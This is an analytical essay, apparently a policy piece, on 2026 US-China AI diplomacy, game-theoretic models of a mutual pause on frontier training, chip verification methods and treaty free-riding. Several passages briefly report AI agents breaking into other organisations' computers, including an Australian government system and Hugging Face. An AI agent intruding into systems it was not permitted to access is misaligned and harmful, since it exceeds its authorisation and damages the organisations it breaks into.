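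In a speech before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". These arrangements could stop an accident from turning into a war. They would also give officials practice in talking about AI, which any later agreement would need, but they don't require either government to slow the training of any model.

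### Trump's refusal to slow down

Trump made clear that he didn't see the dialogue as a step towards restraint. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026). On September 26, the day after the White House announced the dialogue, he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He compared warnings of human extinction to global warming, which he also calls a hoax, and rejected closer cooperation with China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Al Jazeera reported these remarks in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

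On September 29, Trump said that governing AI together with Xi would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* (2026) also quotes Mike Johnson, the Republican House speaker, who had rejected a moratorium the day before "because we'll lose the race to China". According to *Trump Slings Mud* (2026), the Chinese news site Guancha's retelling of a South China Morning Post report, Trump said the contest for superintelligence would have one winner and one loser. He also feared that joint action would reveal American secrets to China.

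On the same day, Trump met technology executives at the White House and published a two-page accord with Google, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. He described the accord as morally binding. Under it, the companies should set up internal controls to keep their systems from unintentionally hacking others, let outside auditors check those controls, and meet regularly, at unspecified intervals, to agree on good practice.

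The accord followed several incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. It shows that the White House accepts that AI systems can misbehave, or at least wants to be seen responding to the problem. But the accord deals with harm from today's systems and sets no limit on training more capable ones.

### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. China's official news agency, Xinhua, published its account that afternoon as Yang and Wang's *Xi Jinping Meets US President Trump* (2026). In it, Xi says that the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's dangers and keep it under human control. AI comes last in his list, after Taiwan, trade, drugs, illegal migration and telephone fraud. Trump suggests closer cooperation on farm products, energy and superintelligence.

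The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to set safety rules for AI together, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik's *Trump Says He Agreed With Xi on Joint AI Safety Measures* (2026). Bessent described a more specific agreement, saying that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that used AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which called for human control only over the use of nuclear weapons and otherwise asked for prudence in developing military AI.

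Xinhua mentions neither joint rules nor military AI. The only shared decision it reports is that the two governments will draw up an action plan for stable relations. The leaders may have discussed military AI without settling anything, or China may have preferred not to publicise a promise that would restrict its armed forces. Bessent may also have presented a general remark about human control as a firmer commitment than it was.

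After the September summit, the White House said both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. In Xinhua's report from Shenzhen, only Trump uses that term, while Xi still says "artificial intelligence". Since the two governments' accounts differ even on a name, their accounts of an agreement about weapons need written confirmation.

Trump's position was unclear. On the day of the meeting he warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later he announced joint safety rules. Bessent said that the competition for AI supremacy would not affect the military agreement. He called keeping the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks.

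Bessent attributes the danger to China's AI. This matters because, in Tan's model, a country that thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's has more reason to race as the danger grows. Evidence that AI is dangerous might therefore make Washington want to go faster, unless the evidence also concerned American systems. The intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents were evidence about American systems, but Trump still refused to slow down.

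### Which game Washington seems to be playing

If Trump means what he says, he believes winning is worth a great deal and the chance of catastrophe is close to zero. Given those beliefs, racing is the best choice whatever China does. That is true in both a prisoner's dilemma and Deadlock, a game in which a country prefers a mutual race to a mutual pause, even one its rival is certain to keep.

Inspections and penalties might persuade a government in a prisoner's dilemma to pause, because it would welcome a pause that it could enforce. They would be useless in Deadlock, where the government doesn't want the pause at all. Trump's stated reasons fit Deadlock better. He has objected that the United States would lose its lead and its secrets by cooperating, and he hasn't asked for terms under which both countries could safely stop. If he wanted a pause but expected China to cheat, he would more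 likely have complained about cheating.

But his administration's conduct doesn't entirely match his words. The United States still licenses the H200, an advanced chip, for sale to China, which would be strange if the contest really had one winner and one loser. Commercial interests may explain this, as may the hope that Chinese companies will remain dependent on American hardware, but in either case the government isn't acting as if every chip could decide the country's future.

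Trump could also be bargaining. The side that is ahead has reason to seem uninterested, since the other side may then offer more, and he expected to see Xi again in Miami in December. But negotiators usually let the other side know what would change their minds, and Trump has not. The further chip restrictions before Shenzhen could have been meant as something to trade away, but Bessent spoke of them as measures that should stay.

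Domestic politics does not fully explain Trump's refusal of a slowdown, which had support among both voters and the industry. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 55 percent of Americans said it would be good to slow AI down, and 73 percent worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Several leading AI executives had also called for a slower pace. Trump may have been thinking of investors, or of Republicans who dislike regulation. His friendlier remarks in November came after the midterm elections, but with so few statements to compare, the timing could be a coincidence.

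The simplest explanation is that he doubts the danger. If so, a serious accident or a persuasive briefing could change his position, but better inspections would make little difference. His is also not the only view in the government. Bessent has spoken of guarding against shared risks, and an executive order in June asked companies to submit their most advanced models for voluntary review before release. A later president might hold quite different beliefs, so China has reason to doubt that any American promise or refusal will last.

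### Which game Beijing seems to be playing

China's public position is much closer to that of a country in a stag hunt. Xi has repeatedly called for coordination and human control, and China Daily has published Zeng Yi's case for slowing down. But like the AI companies' calls for a slowdown, these statements would also make sense in a prisoner's dilemma, especially from the country that is behind.

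Suppose an American official considers it equally likely that Beijing is in either game. If China would call for cooperation in both cases, the call shouldn't change that estimate. An offer to admit inspectors to Chinese data centres would be more informative, because a government that planned to cheat would have more to lose from inspections. If a sincere government had a 50 percent chance of making such an offer and an insincere one 10 percent, the offer would raise the official's confidence that China was sincere from 50 to 83 percent. China's statements at the 2026 summits contain no offer that would be as risky for a government that planned to cheat.

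Chinese state media also have other reasons to stress the danger. Nearly all the alarming examples in China Central Television's programme are American, so viewers could conclude either that AI is dangerous or that Americans can't be trusted with it. In these examples, an OpenAI agent enters an Australian government system, another breaks into the company Hugging Face, and US military intelligence uses AI to prepare a report that wrongly identifies a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material. The programme also quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who says that no country wants AI to take over, just as none wanted nuclear war in the 1950s.

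Beijing's preference for negotiating through the United Nations is another obstacle. According to Guancha, China's foreign ministry says a few countries or companies can't provide an effective solution alone, and the UN should be the main channel. Most proposals for a pause begin with Washington and Beijing. China might accept that in practice, as it accepted the bilateral dialogue. But if Beijing insisted on the UN, the talks would include many countries that are further behind and want to catch up, and they might be even less willing than China to accept a freeze.

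China's chip purchases may be better evidence of its beliefs than its speeches. Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200 while the country tried to build its own chip industry. If Beijing expected the contest to be decided within a year or two, it would probably buy every good chip it could get. Waiting for domestic chips makes more sense if it expects a long competition in which no early lead is final. This fits the view of Rendall and colleagues that China isn't racing to build superintelligence. But Beijing may simply fear that Washington could cut off the supply or tamper with the chips.

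Such a government might place little value on being first, which would make a pause easier to accept but also make it seem less urgent. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared how valuable AI is for global competition. She thinks this makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

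China's continued training of stronger models also doesn't show whether it would prefer a mutual pause. In the stag hunt based on Gan's payoffs, a country should pause only if it is more than two thirds confident that its rival will. A Chinese leader who would gladly have joined a mutual pause therefore has good reason to continue training after hearing Trump promise not to slow down. American officials can then cite China's progress as proof that it would never have paused.

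## Whether cheating can be caught in time

A government that distrusts its rival might still agree to a pause if monitors could expose cheating soon enough for it to respond. The time it has before the rival's secret project overtakes it is called the response window. Gan works out how long this window is, how much monitoring a pause would need, and how both change as the pause goes on.

### How long a stopped leader stays ahead

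Gan considers a follower six months behind the leader and advancing at the same speed, both by doing its own research and by learning from the leader's. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn each month, so it slows as it gets closer and needs about 12 months to catch up.

In the simplest version of the model, the follower catches up in ln(1 + *u*)/δ months. Here δ is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and *u* is the initial ratio of progress from this learning to progress from the follower's own research. If *u* is 3.9 and δ is 13.2 percent, catching up takes 12 months. Gan took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to them, so neither is a finding. The fitted model implies that the follower gets about 80 percent of its progress from the leader.

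Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that this doubles the speed of research every year. A secret project that starts later therefore has more chips and catches up sooner, in 8.61 months after one year of the pause and 5.74 after two, compared with 12 at the start. After two years, the leader has less than half the original time to respond, even though its models are still as far ahead.

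### How much monitoring a pause needs

In Gan's table of payoffs, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2 and a mutual race 1.0. Gan supposes that monitors discover a secret project at random, at an average rate of *m* discoveries a month. If the response window is *w* months, the chance of catching the project in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). The other country then restarts its own training, and both end up in a race worth 1.0. The cheater can therefore expect:

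3.2e^(−*mw*) + 1.0(1 − e^(−*mw*))

Cheating has no advantage if its expected payoff is no more than 2.5, which requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. At that minimum, the monitors have a 32 percent chance of catching the cheater in time. This is enough because a cheater gains only 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails. At the start of the pause, when the window is 12 months, monitors need to be able to expose a secret project in an average of 31 months or less.

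Each country must also prefer a monitored pause to a race. In Gan's model, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, where *m* is the number of discoveries a month. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race before subtracting this amount, so neither country would accept monitoring that produces more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, discoveries a month. Deterrence requires at least 0.383/*w* discoveries a month, where *w* is the window in months. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to this length 18.9 months into the pause.

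| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Discoveries needed per month | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, enough monitoring could still deter cheating, but neither government would want it because it would leave each country with 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from a race.

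At this level of deterrence, a government that cheats anyway would escape detection 68 percent of the time. To catch it 90 percent of the time, monitors would need to make 0.19 discoveries a month at the start of the pause. That would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. Even if both countries spent their whole gain of 1.5 on monitoring, the chance of catching a cheater in time would be only 49 percent. The arrangement therefore suits governments that trust each other to weigh the gains and risks of cheating, but it would worry a government that thought its rival was reckless.

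### What would make an agreement last longer

The table below changes one condition at a time for a pause planned to last three years. Gan calculated every row except the one on stigma, which applies the same formulas to a new case.

| Condition | Response window needed, in months | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 | 31.8 |
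| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.4 | 25.5 |
| A caught cheater suffers a stigma cost of 0.3 | 5.9 | About 23 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | 6.9 | Never holds |

If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would hold almost to its planned end. After month 31.8, a secret project would no longer have time to catch up before training resumed.

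Gan estimates by simulation that matched safety research would lower the chance of catastrophe during a mutual pause from 10 to 6.8 percent, which raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6. A country then gains less by cheating, and both countries would give up more to prevent it.

A follower with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. America's current advantage in chips therefore makes a pause easier to police. But a large lead also gives the follower less to gain from pausing. If the leader had a 60 percent chance of gaining control in a race, instead of 50 percent, the agreement would last only 2.9 months.

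Stigma deters cheating by making discovery worse for the cheater. If a country caught cheating loses 0.3 in standing, allies or trade, it gets 0.7 from the race that follows instead of 1.0. Monitors then need only a 28 percent chance of catching it to deter it, and the critical window falls to ln(2.5/1.8)/0.0556, or 5.9 months. If stigma also cut the cost of monitoring by a tenth, because more employees reported secret work, the agreement would last until about month 26.

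But the stigma must not apply to a country that restarts training in response to cheating. A country that discovers a secret project gets 1.0 by restarting its own training and 0.6 by continuing to wait. If other countries condemned all training equally, and this reduced the 1.0 by more than 0.4, the country would rather wait, and its threat to restart would not deter cheating.

### How far to trust the dates

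The cost of monitoring, like the payoffs, is illustrative, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. It is more certain that the window shrinks, since this follows from the growth of computing power, but how fast it shrinks is also uncertain. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would end at month 10.9.

Several simplifications in the model could move the date in either direction. Monitors never raise a false alarm, and governments don't renegotiate as circumstances change. Gan also assumes the follower always takes 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader. If growing computing power shortened that time too, the agreement could end at month 12.4.

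The result also depends heavily on how dangerous a race is. Under the AI Futures Project's high estimates of the risk, the leader's threat to restart becomes credible only about six months into the pause, and the agreement holds only until month 10.4. If the risk is much lower, with a 28 percent chance that a race ends in catastrophe, the threat is credible from the start. But a pause is then worth so little more than a race that the agreement fails almost immediately unless monitoring becomes cheaper.

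The most serious weakness is that Gan treats a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the leader's frozen systems. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day still loses the race, even when the leader waits the full three years. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's speed. The leader restarts on schedule, overtakes the follower and, in month 39.6, becomes the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

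Cheating therefore helps the follower in this example only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it for a cyberattack or to extract concessions. If all that mattered were who finished first, the leader could safely respond late. A secret advance by the leader would be more dangerous, because the leader does much more research of its own. Gan's calculation of the shrinking window covers the follower's breakout, so it applies mainly to the country less likely to win by cheating.

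### Plan A and its five-year pause

The AI Futures Project released Plan A, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, in July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Before the pause begins in 2035, the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move them all to data centres that the other country can audit. Until the pause, they would let AI advance under a common ceiling.

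On Gan's main figures, a pause of that length would fail before the end of its second year. Extending Gan's equations beyond the three years of the example gives a catch-up time of about two months after four years. For the pause to last five years, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes. The comparison is rough because the pause in Gan's example begins at an earlier stage of AI development.

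Most of the benefit of a pause may come early, which would improve the outlook. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent in a race, 27 percent after a one-year mutual pause, 7 percent after two years and 2.3 percent after three. These figures assume that the first country to finish also removes the danger from the other. If it doesn't, a two-year pause still leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe, because the other country's less careful programme runs to completion.

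The time available to catch a cheater also depends on how many chips it can secretly use. In Gan's model, the follower secretly runs its whole research programme. Under Plan A, nearly all its chips would be in audited data centres, and throwing out the auditors would reveal the breakout. Alexander (2026), who contributed to the plan, reports in *Introducing Plan A* that the forecasters expect to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. If a follower could secretly use only 1.5 percent of its computing power, and could not add to it, it would take about 33 months to catch up under Gan's equations. That time would not shrink during the pause, because the hidden stock would not grow.

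The forecasters are more optimistic still, calculating that a project with the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, a harder goal than catching up with a rival that has paused. Plan A's chances of lasting five years therefore depend on whether inspectors can find nearly all the chips and tell what they are being used for, and whether better algorithms would let a small hidden project achieve what once took a large one.

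### Counting the chips

New chips are the easiest to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could follow each chip to its data centre, and governments could halt production at any factory they could not monitor.

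Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. Using public information, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, about 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That is about 5 percent of the total, more than three times the share Plan A allows for.

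Governments could do better than outside researchers because they can demand sales records. But records that identify a chip's owner may not show where the chip is. Epoch AI had located data centres holding only 15 percent of the chips, though it was looking just for the largest sites. For chips made in China, the United States would depend on records that Chinese companies and officials keep.

### Watching what the chips do

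Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to make sure that a data centre serving ordinary users isn't also training a forbidden model. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways of checking:

- security features built into the chips, which record what each chip has done
- network taps, which copy the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work
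- sensors, such as power meters, that show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- espionage

Governments could start using the last three soon, but these may fail against a small group of loyal conspirators. Baker and colleagues think cheaters could probably get around the technical methods until engineers have done much more development and testing. Plan A allows one to two years for that work.

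Some of the equipment looks affordable. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps inside a data centre would add 0.2 to 1.5 percent to its total cost. A simpler method is to limit how much data chips can exchange, since large training runs normally involve constant communication between them. Experiments in MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* show that such limits affect training and ordinary use differently, and another group, Amodo, has built a prototype. Developers might respond with training methods that require less communication, so inspectors would probably need to combine the limits with other checks.

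In *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose building the rules into the hardware. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that could prove what the chip had done or block forbidden work. To break out of the agreement, a country would then have to defeat the hardware as well as deceive the inspectors.

Neither country would trust a device that the other had designed alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two security processors, one from each side, and locking the chip if their outputs disagree. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If a country had slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production and inspectors tested one in every thousand devices, they would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one compromised chip. That is about twice the chance of detection that Gan's payoffs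 require, though inspectors would also have to recognise the flaw.

Existing chips lack these devices, so countries would have to register those chips and guard against secret stockpiles. Built-in enforcement is therefore more useful for a pause that begins after several years of preparation, as in Plan A, than for one that begins now.

### Small hidden sites

Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden data centres the weakest point in verification. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. In a test, an automated system for examining satellite images identified all the data centres above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

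The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits undeclared groups of chips to 16 H100s, but satellites can reliably find only sites about 600 times larger, with around 10,000 chips. At typical efficiency, a site just below that size would need about six days to perform the computation that trained DeepSeek-R1.

Electricity use might expose smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a group of 16 H100s with its cooling draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes. Few businesses have such steady demand. Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing power at up to 4,000 sites. The electricity company cut the theft by more than 80 percent by comparing the power it sent down each line with what its meters recorded.

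A careful cheater would hide the chips inside a larger business whose own demand concealed theirs. But a large training run would then need many such hosts, and finding one of them would be enough to expose it. Parshall estimates how many random inspections a year would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site within two years, if the cheater used groups of 16 chips in the United States:

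| Size of the hidden training run | Hidden sites needed | Inspections needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 13 | 24,000 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 131 | 2,600 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 1,313 | 270 |

The American workplace-safety regulator carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so a large government could manage even the hardest of these cases. If monitors needed only the 32 percent chance of detection in Gan's example, about 340 inspections a year would be enough to detect the run of 10²⁶ operations. But all these runs exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴, and smaller runs are harder to find.

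Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust the electricity data, so the method is much less suitable for catching a government that controls the grid than for helping a government police its own companies. A state could falsify the readings or generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers. States might also put data centres under the sea, though *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that it isn't clear whether they could do so on the scale frontier training requires. The other side would rely mainly on espionage and whistleblowers to detect a hidden state project.

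### Better algorithms

Hidden sites become more dangerous as algorithms improve. Parshall calculates that a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 20,000 H100s two years, and satellites could find a site that large. If better algorithms cut the computation needed to a third each year, the same result would take about 80 chips after a five-year pause. If restrictions on research slowed the improvement to 50 percent a year, it would take about 2,600. Either site could escape the satellites, but 2,600 advanced chips are much harder to obtain and conceal than 80.

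The draft treaty's ban on such research would depend heavily on the researchers themselves, because inspectors can't easily check whether a few of them have found a better algorithm.

Plan A takes the opposite approach and makes AI research public, so that nobody can hide a breakthrough. The danger is that a hidden project could use everything the legal developers published. To limit this, the plan would get most of its progress from larger training runs, which a project with few chips could not copy. That might work while AI is advancing under the common ceiling. But during the five-year pause, legal developers couldn't use larger runs to make their systems more capable, and a hidden project could still apply any published advance in algorithms.

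### What openness gives away

The main drawback of monitoring may be the secrets it exposes rather than its expense. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue, in Gan's summary, that the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model may also learn how its owner trains permitted ones, what the armed forces use them for, and where a missile or cyberattack would do the most damage.

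Gan's model leaves out the harm from secrets exposed by inspections, which could be enough to prevent an agreement. In the main example, an agreement can begin only if monitoring costs less than about 1.7 times what Gan assumes. If the exposed secrets did as much harm as the inspections cost, the total would be twice what Gan assumes, and neither country would sign.

Inspections could also shorten the catch-up time they are supposed to protect, by helping the follower learn from the leader. Gan finds that halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader would lengthen its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. By the same equations, doubling that rate would cut the time to about nine months. The United States has more to lose from this because China has more to learn from it, and Trump has already objected to cooperation on these grounds. China also has reason to be cautious,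 because inspectors would map the data centres that an American attack would target.

Engineers can reduce the conflict between openness and security, but doing so adds another problem of trust. Baker and colleagues favour devices that analyse a data centre's activity on site and disclose only whether that activity broke the rules. The inspecting country must then trust that nobody has tampered with the device, and the inspected country must trust that it isn't sending out anything else. Random visits and whistleblowers need less new technology, but they give each government less control over which secrets the other side learns.

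## Whether smaller developers would free-ride

Inspections can show whether the United States and China are keeping to a pause, but other countries could free-ride on it openly by never signing. Economists know this problem from treaties on fish stocks, the ozone layer and the climate, where every country would rather the others cut back.

### Why a treaty between equals stays small

No world government can force a country to sign a treaty or stay in one. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett therefore studied treaties that need no outside enforcement because no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

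In a simple model, ten equal countries all train frontier AI. Each country that pauses gives up benefits worth 1 and gives every country, including itself, a safety benefit worth 0.3. A country that pauses alone loses 0.7, so none pauses. But if all ten paused, each would gain 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2.

In Barrett's treaty game, countries first decide whether to join. The members then decide together whether to pause, and each outsider decides for itself. Three members would each lose 0.1 by pausing, so they wouldn't pause, but four would because each would gain 0.2. Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides on Barrett's work, gives the general rule. If a country's effort takes 1 from its own payoff and adds *b* to every country's, including its own, the size of the stable coalition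 is the smallest whole number above 1/*b*. Here *b* is 0.3 and 1/*b* is about 3.3, so the coalition has four members.

When four developers pause, the six outsiders get 1.2 each and the members get 0.2 each. An outsider that joined would get only 0.5, so it stays out. A member that left would get nothing, because the other three would stop pausing. A coalition of five would not last, because any member could leave and get 1.2 instead of 0.5 while the other four kept pausing.

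The table shows how the result changes with the value of each pause.

| Safety each pause gives every country | Countries that pause | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Each would get if all ten paused | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 7 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.5 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 5 | 20% |

The more valuable each country's pause is, the fewer countries it takes to make pausing worthwhile, and the more can stay outside the agreement. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, calls it an "important yet depressing" result that cooperation is often harder when it would bring the largest gains.

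The threat of a permanent race, which might hold two rivals to a pause, also works less well with ten countries. If one of the ten resumed training, the other nine would still get 1.7 each by continuing the pause without it, and nothing by abandoning the pause. They would probably continue, and the defector knows this. Barrett makes the same point about treaties in general, arguing that full cooperation may be impossible to sustain among three or more countries that can renegotiate.

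Negotiators can get every country to join by asking for less, but then each country contributes too little. For AI, the result might be a worldwide agreement that requires countries to report accidents but does not restrict frontier training.

### A penalty that brings everyone in

In the main example, an outsider gains 0.7 by staying out, whether three other countries are pausing or nine. A penalty just above 0.7 therefore makes joining better than staying out in every case. The calculation is the same whether the outsider loses trade, chips, reputation or some of each.

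The result depends on who imposes the penalty, because a penalty imposed by members grows as more countries join. If each member can take 0.2 from an outsider, the four original members can take 0.8, which is enough to bring in a fifth country and then all the rest. If each can take only 0.1, the four can take 0.4. A country then gains by joining only after eight others have joined, so a penalty this weak can hold a large coalition together but can't expand one that starts with four.

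The members must also be willing to carry out the threat. If each member loses 0.05 by punishing one outsider, it loses 0.3 by punishing six, which is more than the 0.2 it gains from the pause. The four members would punish all six only if they expected the outsiders to give in soon.

Barrett argues that a penalty strong enough to keep countries from staying out will also deter members from breaking the rules, because the most a member can do is act as a non-member would. This argument applies to open violations, but a country that runs a secret AI project can escape the penalty it would face for withdrawing openly, so a pause would need inspections even if every country had signed.

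### What the ozone and climate treaties suggest

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, overcame free-riding with a trade penalty. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) explains that the protocol bans trade in the chemicals, and in products containing them, between members and non-members. Members have never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough to deter free-riding.

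The threat was believable because members had a reason to carry it out. Without a ban, production would have moved to countries outside the treaty and undone the members' efforts, a problem economists call leakage. The treaty also gave poorer countries looser limits at first and paid their compliance costs from a fund to which richer countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. Barrett thinks such payments make the threat of penalties fairer.

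A ban on selling AI chips to non-members would have much the same logic. A chip sold to a non-member could help train the system that members fear, so members would have reason to withhold it even if they didn't care about punishing anyone. But the ozone treaty had advantages that a pause would lack. The benefits of protecting the ozone layer were large compared with the costs. The companies that made the old chemicals were also well placed to make and sell the replacements, whereas AI companies have no obvious replacement for a new frontier model.

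*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposed a penalty on trade in general for countries that stay outside a climate coalition. Nordhaus found that without penalties, the only stable coalitions made minimal emissions cuts, while small trade penalties on non-members could hold a large coalition together. According to the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the modelling suggests that a 3 percent tariff on everything non-members sell to members would strongly encourage non-members to adopt a carbon price of $25 a ton.

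Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, object that Nordhaus assumes every country has promised not to retaliate. A country facing a tariff would normally impose one of its own. In the ten-country example, suppose a tariff war between any two countries costs each 0.2. A country that joins avoids a tariff war with the members but starts one with the remaining outsiders. It then gains by joining only if at least seven others have joined, compared with four if outsiders never retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg show that when outsiders can retaliate, the tipping point is always more than half of the other countries.

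A treaty can reduce this risk by taking effect only after enough countries have signed. If it has no effect until seven countries sign, a country loses nothing by signing early. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this idea with German students who played for money in groups of five. In some groups, any one player could impose the linked penalties on everyone. In others, the penalties applied only if the number of players who voted for them reached the tipping point, and those players then had to contribute.

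| Value of trade | Any one player could start the penalties | Enough players had to vote for them |
|---|---|---|
| High | 19 of 20 groups tried them; 15 succeeded | 19 of 20 tried them; almost all succeeded |
| Low | All 20 tried them; fewer than half succeeded | 15 of 20 tried them and succeeded |

Penalties that one player could start alone were riskiest when trade was worth little. The results favour a treaty that begins with many members and withholds something valuable from non-members. But the players all faced the same payoffs and knew what they were. Governments deciding about AI would disagree about how dangerous it is and how much they would give up by pausing.

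### Two large developers and many small ones

The ten countries in the example are equal, but the United States and China do nearly all frontier training. Suppose instead that a pause by either leader makes every country safer by 0.9, and a pause by any of eight smaller developers by 0.15. If each country still loses 1 by pausing, each leader comes out 0.8 ahead when both pause, and neither gains by leaving. Their pause alone provides 60 percent of the safety that a pause by all ten would.

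A smaller developer that paused as well would have a net loss of 0.85 if it gave up as much as a leader does. But a country with no frontier project has little to stop. If it gave up only 0.2, its net loss would be 0.05, and the leaders could compensate all eight smaller developers for 0.4 in total. Bringing them in would make each leader safer by 1.2, so either leader would gain even if it provided all the compensation itself.

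As the smaller developers improved, they would need more compensation to join. If each had to give up 1 to join, compensating all eight would take 6.8, far more than the 2.4 that the two leaders would gain together. The United States and China therefore have good reason to bring other countries in early, while those countries have less to give up.

In the ten-country example, the benefit also depends on everyone's combined restraint, so a pause by nine countries is nearly as good as a pause by ten. That fits carbon emissions better than superintelligence, which may be what economists call a weakest-link problem, because a single careless project at the frontier might cause a catastrophe. *The Corona-Pandemic*, an article on governing the response to the virus, describes an experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues in which each player picks a number from 1 to 7. A player who picks 7 gets 130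 if everyone else does the same, but only 10 if anyone picks 1. A player who picks 1 gets 70 whatever the others do.

Nobody in this game gains by being the only one to pick a low number. People pick low numbers because they fear that somebody else will. A pause would be similar if each of ten countries gave up 1 by pausing and gained 3 only if all ten paused. Each would rather join a full pause and end up with 2 than spoil it and get 0. But a country that paused while another did not would lose 1. If it treated the others' decisions as independent, it would have to be about 89 percent confident in each of the nine before pausing was worthwhile.

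This removes the temptation to free-ride only for governments that believe in the danger. A government that didn't believe in it would see no benefit in being the tenth country to pause, and could still endanger the other nine.

### How quickly an outsider could catch up

The least careful developer can cause a catastrophe only if its systems are powerful enough, so a company several years behind could train new models for some time without making the pause less safe.

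Gan's equations, in which a follower slows down as it runs out of the leader's work to copy, can give a rough idea of how long catching up would take. Suppose a smaller developer is two years behind and gets 90 percent of its progress from the leaders' work and the rest from its own research. Both figures are guesses. If it keeps getting more chips, its own research doubles in speed every year, as Gan assumes for the United States and China.

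| | It keeps getting more chips | It gets no more chips |
|---|---|---|
| It can still learn from the leaders' earlier work | 33 months | 61 months |
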